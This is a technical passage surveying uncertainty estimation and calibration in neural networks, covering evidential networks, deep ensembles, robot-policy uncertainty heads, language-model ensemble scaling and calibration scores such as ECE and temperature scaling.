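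BatchEnsemble's results were all close to the single network's, and its members hardly disagreed even about house numbers. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the four members had almost identical weights and gave nearly identical answers. Members that share training tend to lose diversity in other designs too. Dropout did better than the toy experiments might suggest. Its disagreement rose more than fivefold on house numbers, and it was better calibrated than the single network but no better at detecting the house numbers.

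The original BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, since the original work used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. It did not measure disagreement between members, so the larger networks may have improved accuracy without making the members more diverse. A team that uses a weight-sharing ensemble can check its diversity by counting how often the members give different answers.

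### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of label probabilities. For each label *k*, the network produces a non-negative number *eₖ*, called evidence, which works like a count of observed cases. The parameters of the Dirichlet distribution are αₖ = *eₖ* + 1. If *S* is the sum of the parameters and *K* is the number of labels, the predicted probabilities are αₖ/*S* and the uncertainty is *u* = *K*/*S*.

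| Evidence for three labels | Predicted probabilities | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities but different *u*, like the unknown Swahili word and the fair coin. The network makes this distinction in one pass, which is the main attraction. Yoon and Kim (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* that dropout and deep ensembles need several passes, which can be too slow for a system that must react in real time.

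The weak point is training, because the data contain labels but no correct amounts of evidence. The usual loss draws probabilities from the network's distribution *Q* and averages their squared errors. For a coin, with θ the probability of heads, θ̄ its mean under *Q*, and *y* equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[(y-\theta)^2\big] = (y-\bar\theta)^2 + \text{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

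Any spread in *Q* adds to the loss. Suppose a coin has landed heads five times in ten flips. A Bayesian who began with no preference would hold a distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.019, for an average loss of 0.269. A distribution that puts all its weight on 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Complete certainty therefore gives the lowest loss, whether the coin has been flipped ten times or a million. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves this for a broad class of losses that includes squared error and the logarithmic loss.

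Some methods average the probabilities before computing the loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse both versions in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* In the coin example, averaging first reduces the loss to (*y* − θ̄)², so every distribution with the same mean has the same loss and the data do not determine the spread.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of suitable data. A network can learn a coin's probability of heads from flips because their outcomes depend on that probability. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need probabilities sampled from that distribution, but a coin has only one true probability of heads.

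Designers of evidential networks counter the collapse with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the uniform distribution. The amount of uncertainty then depends on λ. Bengs and colleagues computed the loss-minimising distribution for 1,000 flips of a fair coin. On a scale where 0 bits is certainty and about 10 bits is complete ignorance, its uncertainty was 0 bits for λ = 0.00001, 4.9 for 0.1, 6.4 for 1 and 8.2 for 10. A coin that landed heads 5% of the time gave similar values.

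With λ at 0.1 or above, the uncertainty shrank as the flips accumulated, but the labels cannot be used to determine which λ is right. The theorems show that a very small λ leads to false certainty and that a large one prevents the distribution from settling on the truth even with unlimited data. They do not rule out a suitable range in between. A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concludes more generally that there seems to be no loss on observed labels that is minimized only by a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty, and that learning to report it requires a prior.

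Defenders of evidential networks have mostly responded to criticism by making weaker claims for the method. Meinert and colleagues regard it as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) adopts their view. With a penalty and early stopping, training ends before the distribution collapses. Jürgens and colleagues grant that tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs need only a ranking, which uncertainty estimates can provide even if their absolute values are meaningless. A ranking is enough for a system that reviews its 100 most uncertain cases, but not for one that must determine whether the chance of error exceeds 1%.

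In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) say that *u* expresses "distributional" uncertainty about the label probabilities, not epistemic uncertainty about the model, because an evidential network has one fixed set of weights. They accept that this uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They show that *u* closely follows two Bayesian measures of distributional uncertainty as images become more corrupted, but this is weak support, because all three come from the same Dirichlet distribution and must fall as *S* grows. The detection results are better evidence. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish its photographs from images of house numbers, the new version's uncertainty scored 92.6 out of 100 on a precision–recall measure, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method. With photographs of other objects, it scored lower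 than the best earlier method, 85.4 against 87.7.

Yoon and Kim replace the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. They trained on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The standard evidential network gave ambiguous digits and clothing overlapping levels of epistemic uncertainty, while the flexible version separated them. They report that its uncertainty falls with more data. But their loss still averages squared errors over the predicted distribution, which penalises spread. Any useful spread must come from the architecture and how training proceeds, and a team would have to test it on its own data.

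### Estimates added to robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images, a written instruction and a robot's joint readings into movements. Training a second one to measure how much the two disagree is expensive, so researchers have tried adding uncertainty estimates to a model that is already trained.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, did this for SmolVLA, a small model that performs simulated household tasks. Their estimator, called a head, compares the model's internal representation *z* of a situation with its representations *Z* of the training demonstrations. It is one of several methods based on distance in a network's features. A kernel *k* gives two situations a similarity between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is the variance of a Gaussian process:

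$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

where *K* contains the similarities among the demonstrations and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and a negligible λ, this is 1 − *k*². It is 0 for an identical situation, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and close to 1 far away. Adding a demonstration lowers the uncertainty around it, as a measure of missing knowledge should. Scoring 500 situations took 0.8 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for disagreement between two separately trained models.

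The low-compute head predicted which tasks the robot would fail about as well as the two-model ensemble did. The correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the head and 0.75 for the ensemble. However, counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82, so this test mainly measures how well a method tracks which tasks the training covered. Within a task, the best head had an AUC of only 0.61 for telling failures from successes, and the ensemble had 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are low partly because of chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same situation.

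Keller and colleagues then altered the inputs deliberately. Their best head detected paraphrased instructions and a blacked-out wrist camera almost perfectly. It did much worse when the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 centimetres (AUC 0.62), and a head that needs less compute did no better than chance (0.50). A head that read only the joint and position data detected this error every time. Heads that read only one input could not detect an instruction from another task whose objects were missing from the scene, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. The best head detected it with an AUC of 1.00.

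Unfamiliar inputs varied widely in how much they lowered the success rate, even when the best head detected them almost perfectly. Some of these changes lowered it by less than 20 percentage points, and others lowered it to zero. Some changes to the scene that the head detected only moderately well lowered it by about 40 points. Whether deferral helped also depended on how well the second model, which stood in for a human, handled the change. It had trained on these kinds of alterations. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded in 50% of runs, while the first model always failed. When something partly hid the target object, it did 9 points worse than the first model. These results come from one small model in one simulator.

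In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make four copies of a trained model, add random numbers to some of each copy's weights, and measure how much the planned movements of the copies and the original differ. In 6,000 simulated runs with altered positions, surroundings or objects, this gave an average AUC of 0.866 for detecting failures, compared with 0.814 for drawing several movements from the unaltered model. In one failure that the method caught in advance, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been during training. The method did worst, with an AUC of 0.640, when objects in one group of tasks had moved. The robot succeeded in only 21% of those runs.

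On a real robot trained to pick up a green cup and tested with a black one, the method reached an AUC of 0.862 over 50 runs, while a detector of unfamiliar internal representations reached 0.948. The method's result also depended on the strength of the random changes. Lee and Har used 0.6 in simulation, but on the real robot 0.1 worked best and 0.3 gave an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. As with the dropout rate, the training data do not determine this setting. Lee and Har chose it for the real robot using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so a team needs some recorded failures before it can rely on the method's alarm.

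## Getting an estimate from several trained networks

Researchers usually treat a deep ensemble as the baseline that new methods should beat. Its members have the same architecture and training data, but each is trained from different random starting weights, with the examples in a different random order. A number called the seed controls both. The training loss of a large network has many low points, so the runs usually end with very different weights.

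To measure how much the members disagree, a team can use the entropy formula from the first section or sum the variance of each label's probability across the members. Five members take five times the compute of one, both in training and in use, though they can run in parallel.

What the variance measures is mathematically certain. The Brier score of a prediction is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the identity

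$$\text{average Brier score of the members} - \text{Brier score of the ensemble} = \text{variance}$$

If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the first label is correct, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The averaged prediction, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5. The difference of 0.32 is the sum of the variances of the members' predictions, which are 0.16 for each label.

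Disagreement therefore equals the amount of error that averaging removes. If all members make the same mistake, the disagreement is zero and averaging removes none of the error. Disagreement is thus a poorer measure of a lack of knowledge when the members share more of their error.

### Disagreement on shifted images

The usual argument for deep ensembles is that the training data force the members to agree on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ elsewhere. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared ordinary test images with shifted ones, including newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object and images with artificial blur or fog.

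Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as the argument predicts, but so was each member's own uncertainty. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which single members were equally uncertain on average, the disagreement was nearly the same. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. In these tests, measuring disagreement added almost no information about the shift beyond a single member's probabilities. The researchers also ran exact Bayesian inference on a problem simple enough to allow it, and this did produce extra variance on shifted inputs.

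In one comparison, an ensemble of four 18-layer networks and a single wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. High disagreement among the ensemble's networks on an image thus partly indicates that a larger network would do better on it.

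These results date from 2022 and concern image classifiers of moderate size. Every shifted image still showed a kind of object found in the training data. In the BatchEnsemble comparison described earlier, a deep ensemble was better than a single network of the same size at detecting house numbers, a new kind of input. That comparison did not include a larger single network.

### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

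Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first considers an ensemble in which each member averages the predictions of *M* networks. Each average estimates the same quantity, the expected prediction over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. As *M* grows, the averages converge to that expectation, so the disagreement between them goes to zero. If single networks' probabilities for "cat" have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1 for averages of four networks and 0.02 for averages of 100.

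The individual networks still differ as much as before. Their total disagreement splits into two terms:

$$\text{disagreement among all networks} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{disagreement within groups}$$

Anyone who looks only at the group averages misses the second term.

Kirsch divided 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. On pictures of house numbers, the disagreement between groups concentrated on smaller values as the groups grew. Disagreement also became slowly worse at separating house numbers from ordinary photographs. Some of this decline may have come from having fewer groups to compare. In a toy regression that always used ten groups, disagreement still shrank as the groups grew from one network to 64.

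A single wide network may behave like a group of networks, because its layers add up the signals of many units. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. These results are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it.

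In the digit experiment, the ranking of inputs held up as width increased, and the AUC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly. The practical danger is in reusing an old threshold. An alarm set at 0.3 bits for an ensemble of narrow networks would go off less often for an ensemble of wide ones, even on the same unfamiliar inputs.

Part of the shrinkage comes from the arithmetic of small ensembles. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of average entropy and disagreement. Suppose four of five members give "cat" a probability of 100% and the fifth gives it 99%, with the rest on "dog". The total uncertainty is 0.021 bits, of which average entropy accounts for 0.016 and disagreement for 0.005, or 22%. This is the largest share disagreement can have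 at that total with five members. With ten members the limit rises to 32%.

Christensen and colleagues proved where this limit lies for two labels and conjectured that the same pattern holds for more. The limit matters only when the average entropy of the *N* members is below 1/*N* bits, which is 0.2 bits for an ensemble of five. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. In experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million weights, disagreement's share of the total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose when the ensemble had more members. A small share in a confident ensemble is therefore poor evidence that the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

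### How the training procedure sets the spread

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that disagreement can be far too low or far too high, depending on how the networks are trained. The first theorem covers training that leads every network to the same best prediction. In the example of the box of two bent coins, suppose each training case is a new draw from the box and the result of one flip. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50%, and with enough training every network reaches it. There is then no disagreement, although the networks' predictions don't identify which coin is on the table.

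An experiment trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem equivalent to the coin problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.531 bits throughout, but disagreement between the members fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. To represent the uncertainty correctly, half the members would have to predict 90% and the other half 10%, but ordinary training penalises both predictions.

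The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many different weights fit the data perfectly. It concerns a linear unit with more weights than training examples and no noise. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights only along the directions of the training inputs. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. If these values have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the members' predictions for a new input *x* is

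$$\text{Var} = \alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2$$

Here *Px* is the part of *x* at right angles to every training input, and ‖*Px*‖² is its squared length. In the earlier example of a linear unit, every training input consisted of 100 ones. An input of 50 ones and 50 minus ones is at right angles to these, so *Px* is the whole input and ‖*Px*‖² is 100. The standard deviation is then 10α, which is 10 if α is 1 and 0.1 if α is 0.01. The user chooses α when setting up training, often without considering uncertainty.

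A Bayesian who expects the true weights to have a standard deviation of τ would get a variance of τ²‖*Px*‖². The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 members, the ensemble's variance followed the formula α²‖*Px*‖² with a median error of 1.9%. It matched the Bayesian variance only where α equaled τ.

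Under this theorem, the ensemble still ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian does, because the factor ‖*Px*‖² is the same in both formulas. Only the scale is arbitrary. In practice, deep ensembles fall somewhere between the cases the two theorems describe, since teams stop training early and tune the starting weights for accuracy.

### Visible and invisible error in language models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates how much of a model's lack of knowledge disagreement within an ensemble reveals. A language model predicts the next token, or word piece, from the preceding text. Its average loss cannot fall below a floor *E*, because text is partly unpredictable. If the model is calibrated, its loss above *E* equals its epistemic uncertainty averaged over the text, which is the information about the next token that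 the preceding text contains but the prediction misses. Recalibrating 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests that they were already approximately calibrated.

The excess loss of an average member splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{excess loss of a member}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

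where *L̄* is the members' average loss and *L*ₑₙₛ is the loss of the ensemble. The visible part is the improvement from pooling the members, as in the identity for the Brier score. The invisible part is what remains after pooling, including every error that the members share because they are all too small or have the same architecture.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly pool the predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. The visible part then depends only on the predictions. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average loss is 1.737 bits whichever label is correct. The pooled prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has a loss of 1 bit. The visible part is the difference, 0.737 bits.

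They measured it for 72 groups of public language models, with up to 671 billion parameters (weights) per model, and for small models of their own that predict text one character at a time. They tested the public models on web pages from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. One family, DataDecide C4, has three separately trained models at each size. The table gives this family's losses in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) per byte of text. It sets *E* to 0.334, the lowest loss any tested model reached, and scales the visible part up to what a very large ensemble would show.

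| Parameters per model | Visible | Invisible | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 million | 0.034 | 0.321 | 9.5% |
| 372 million | 0.025 | 0.214 | 10.4% |
| 1,280 million | 0.021 | 0.155 | 11.8% |

Both parts shrink as the models grow, and power laws describe the decline well. With *N* for the number of parameters and a slightly lower estimate of the floor (0.317), the fits for this family are

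$$\text{visible} \propto N^{-0.162} \qquad\qquad \text{invisible} \propto N^{-0.240}$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the visible part of the error by 10⁻⁰·¹⁶², or 0.69, and the invisible part by 10⁻⁰·²⁴⁰, or 0.58, so the ratio of visible to invisible error rises by about 20%. A model that starts with 10 units of visible error and 90 of invisible error ends with 6.9 and 51.8, which raises the visible share from 10% to 11.7%. Disagreement can therefore shrink with size, as in Kirsch's experiments, while revealing a growing share of the remaining error.

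The invisible part fell faster in all six series of models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted. The exact exponents are less certain. For the Pythia family, the visible exponent is 0.138 when fitted to all five sizes and 0.200 when fitted to only the three largest. The floor, *E*, is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how unpredictable text is. If *E* were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share of the public models would shrink with size. The researchers' estimates of *E* are higher, from 0.26 to 0.33.

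Even if the trend continues up to models with a trillion parameters, disagreement would reveal only 13% to 33% of the error, depending on the model family. Low disagreement among language models is therefore weak evidence that their answers are correct.

Disagreement was more useful for finding the passages where a model's predictions were worst. The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers measured how far each smaller model's predictions were from those of a stronger model. At the largest sizes in four public model families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this distance, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single model. For the character models, entropy was better at every size. The test misses errors that the stronger model shares.

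Most ensembles still had higher loss than one larger model with the same total number of parameters, consistent with the findings of Abe and colleagues. The gap narrowed with scale. The fitted laws predict that a pair will eventually beat a single model, but the predicted size at which this happens ranges from 20 billion to more than a thousand trillion parameters per member, depending on the family, the comparison and *E*. Many ensembles already had lower loss than the larger model on specialised text such as chess games and formal proofs, where disagreement could be several times higher.

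### Members that share part of their training

A team can save compute by training one network part of the way and then splitting the run into several branches, each with its own order of the remaining data. This is called late branching. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried it with character models of up to 170 million parameters. If the split comes after *b* of *T* units of training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, is approximately

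$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Splitting the networks a tenth of the way through training loses about 31% of their disagreement, and splitting them halfway through loses 63%. For a pair of networks, splitting halfway saves only a quarter of the training compute. The formula fits splits up to 62.5% of the way through training, but it must fail near the end. For a split at the very end, it gives a loss of 86%, when the true loss is 100% because the networks are identical.

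Many teams share even more, freezing the weights of one finished language model and training several small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters. In the experiment, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of full branches from the same point. Methods that explore the weights around one trained solution, such as the Laplace approximation, probably miss disagreement for the same reason.

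Rewarding the branches for disagreeing raised their disagreement 2.3- to 2.7-fold, but it also made them individually worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the ensemble. Disagreement produced this way mostly reflects new errors rather than existing ones.

### A failure on road networks and a success with El Niño

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules or road maps. In one task, the networks fill in missing traffic speeds on a road map. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distributions fit the true speeds better.

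| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread for every road | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that its overall score was worse. Each network's variance output was too small. Disagreement between the networks could have made up for this, but their predictions were nearly the same. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at roads with known speeds, where it should have been lowest.

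Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of graph networks on eight datasets. On three classification tasks, the ensemble raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and reached 14% on one dataset. Ten members did no better than five. They attribute the agreement between members to the way a graph network repeatedly combines each point's information with that of its neighbours, which smooths out the members' differences. They derive a bound that connects this smoothing to low variance. The dataset with the largest gain is one where neighbouring points tend to differ, as this explanation predicts.

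Disagreement worked much better in a climate study. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. The networks received three months of simulated ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds, and predicted which of four states the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. The researchers trained one ensemble on the simulated years 1850 to 1949, then tested it on other simulations that ran to 2098 under a scenario of strong warming.

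As the climate moved away from the training period, the forecasts got worse and disagreement among the members rose with the errors, while their average entropy became a less reliable warning. Disagreement therefore added information that a single network's probabilities lacked, unlike in the image experiments of Abe and colleagues. All of the data came from one climate model, so the study does not show that the same would happen with real observations. The two studies suggest that a team should test disagreement on its own kind of data, since success with images or climate maps does not carry over to graphs.

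### Choosing the members

Five members are a reasonable default, but more can help. In the climate study, accuracy and the quality of the probabilities improved up to about 10 to 20 members and then levelled off. Measured disagreement also tends to grow with the number of members. With *M* independent members, the measured variance is on average (*M* − 1)/*M* of its value for a very large ensemble, which is half for two members, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A team that changes the number of members should correct for this factor or reset its thresholds.

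It is better to train the members separately from the start if there is enough compute. Giving each member a different data order as well as different starting weights takes no extra compute, but it increased disagreement by only about 4% in the character models. If members have to share some training, splitting them early preserves much more of the disagreement than splitting them late.

There is only weak evidence that mixing architectures exposes errors that one architecture always makes. Abe and colleagues combined networks of different designs and similar accuracy, and found that these ensembles were no more accurate on shifted images than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar images. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired models from two generations of the Qwen family, which differ in training data and methods. Disagreement within these pairs still shrank with size at about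 the same slow rate as in the other families.

Training members on different data can cover situations that a shared dataset leaves out. If every member learned to drive in San Francisco, none of them has seen snow, and retraining them with new random seeds won't change that. Some members could train on roads from other cities instead. But a less accurate member also raises disagreement, and including it in the average can make the ensemble's predictions worse than those of the best member alone. A team that mixes members should therefore compare the ensemble with its best member as well as its average one.

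## Measuring calibration on familiar and shifted data

A team whose system defers when the estimated chance of error exceeds 1% needs evidence that the estimate is accurate. The simplest case is a classifier's confidence in its chosen label. The evidence has to come from held-out cases, which are labelled but were not used to train the network or adjust its probabilities.

### The standard test

The team sorts the held-out cases by confidence and divides them into bins, often 15. For each bin it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases *n_b* in each bin:

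$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

If 600 cases have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 72%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points, or 0.038.

Small samples inflate this number. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of about 80% in every case, and each of the 15 bins holds 100 cases. The number of correct answers in a bin varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4, so a bin's accuracy misses 80% by about 3.2 points on average. The ECE ignores the sign of each miss, so the misses cannot cancel. For *m* cases per bin and a confidence of *p*, the expected score of a perfect network is roughly

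$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero expected calibration error (ECE). If the model is right about 80% of the time in each bin, its ECE averages 3.2% with 100 cases per bin, 1% with 1,000 and 0.3% with 10,000. An ECE of 3% on 1,500 cases split evenly into 15 bins is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. A team can measure this effect on its own data by replacing each real outcome with a random one drawn at the stated probability, recomputing the ECE, and repeating this a few hundred times. Only a score well above the simulated ones indicates a real problem. Using fewer bins reduces the inflation, but overconfident and underconfident cases can then cancel within a bin.

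### What each score rewards

A low ECE does not make a network useful, because the program that gave every clinic patient the same 30% base rate was perfectly calibrated. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point and also reports two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the log loss (the usual training loss, averaged over the test cases).

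Suppose a test can separate the two thirds of the clinic's patients who have a 10% risk from the one third who have a 70% risk. The table compares three programs, assuming unlimited test data.

| Stated chance of disease | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 2% and 95% for the same two groups | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

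The ECE cannot distinguish the useless program from the ideal one, and it ranks the overconfident program last. Both proper scores rank the overconfident program above the useless one, because it at least separates the patients. The Brier score splits into terms that show why:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty is the score a program would get by always predicting the base rate, here 0.42. Resolution is the credit for separating groups with different risks, and it is 0.16 for the last two programs. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is 0.05 for the overconfident program and zero for the others.

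The proper scores differ most on rare events. If a harm has a true chance of 1% and a program gives it 0.01%, the expected Brier score is only 1% higher than for a forecast of 1%, while the expected log loss is 65% higher. Log loss is the better choice when the safety method must catch rare harms. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average log loss.

### Why even a linear classifier is overconfident

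Overconfidence also arises in logistic regression, although it is usually attributed to large networks memorising their training data. Logistic regression computes a score *s* from a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). The overconfidence depends on the ratio *n*/*d* of training examples to input dimensions.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 inputs each, so *n*/*d* was 5, a ratio that statisticians often consider safe. The labels came from a true logistic model. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average, and they also contained more random error than classical formulas predict. For a new case, their figures imply

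$$\text{fitted score} \approx 1.5 \times \text{true score} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.1, nearly as large as the 2.2 of the true scores. A fitted score of 2.94 corresponds to a stated probability of 95%. Part of such a high score is usually favourable noise, so the true scores of these cases average only about 1.4, and the label actually occurs about 75% of the time. When the classifier gives 99%, the label occurs about 85% of the time.

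Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that this is systematic. They let *n* and *d* grow together at a fixed ratio and assumed bell-curve inputs, labels from a logistic model and no penalty on large weights. For every stated probability *p* above 50%, when *n*/*d* is large,

$$p - \text{true frequency} \approx C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

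Doubling the number of examples therefore halves the overconfidence. Classical theory, which keeps *d* fixed while *n* grows, predicts errors in either direction equally often. Bai and colleagues also fitted the model to 25,000 real photographs with 3,072 values each (*n*/*d* of about 8) and again found overconfidence. However, they constructed a different curve for turning scores into probabilities that makes the classifier slightly underconfident between 50% and 51%, so the result does not hold for every such curve.

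Overconfidence becomes extreme when *n*/*d* is low. In one noisy example from *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022), the training labels become perfectly separable when *n*/*d* falls below about 2.4. Larger weights then always lower the training loss, so without a penalty the confidence approaches 100% on almost every input. A penalty on large weights reduces the overconfidence, and a strong one makes the classifier underconfident. In most of the paper's settings, choosing the penalty by log loss on held-out data left less overconfidence than choosing it by the number of errors. A Bayesian classifier with the correct prior and noise level was calibrated at every ratio.

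These results are most relevant when a team freezes a pretrained network and trains a new last layer on a few thousand cases, because that layer is a linear classifier. They do not give a figure for a whole deep network, which is not linear and often has more weights than examples.

### Rescaling the probabilities

The linear theory also suggests a correction. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show that it depends on the angle between the fitted weights and the true ones. The larger the angle, the closer the probabilities must move to an uninformed guess. In the example with 800 inputs, the angle is about 32 degrees, and dividing every score by about 2.6 lowers a predicted probability of 95% to 75% and one of 99% to 85%.

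Platt scaling can find that divisor without knowing the angle. It multiplies the score by one number and adds another, choosing both to minimise the log loss on held-out cases. Li and Sur proved that with enough held-out data this gives calibrated probabilities in high dimensions, if the inputs follow a normal distribution and the labels follow a probit curve, which closely resembles the logistic one.

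Temperature scaling does nearly the same for a network with many labels, using a single divisor *T*, the temperature:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

With *T* = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" give "cat" a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that temperature scaling on ImageNet cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent image network, from 0.094 to 0.016, and that of an older Vision Transformer from 0.038 to 0.021.

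A single temperature raises or lowers the confidence of all cases together. An ensemble may need both changes at once, for example if its members are too unsure about familiar inputs but disagree too little about unfamiliar ones. The method in *JUCAL* therefore fits two constants on held-out data. If *f_m* is the list of scores from member *m* and *f̄* is the average over the *M* members, the calibrated prediction is

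$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant *c*₁ is a temperature for each member, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part, and *c*₂ scales the disagreement between members. Suppose a two-member ensemble chooses between two labels. On one input, both members give the first label a score of 1 relative to the second, and on another their scores are 3 and −1. The averaged probabilities of the first label are 73% and 61%. With *c*₁ = 0.8 and *c*₂ = 2, they become 78% and 51%, so confidence rises where the members agree and falls where they don't.

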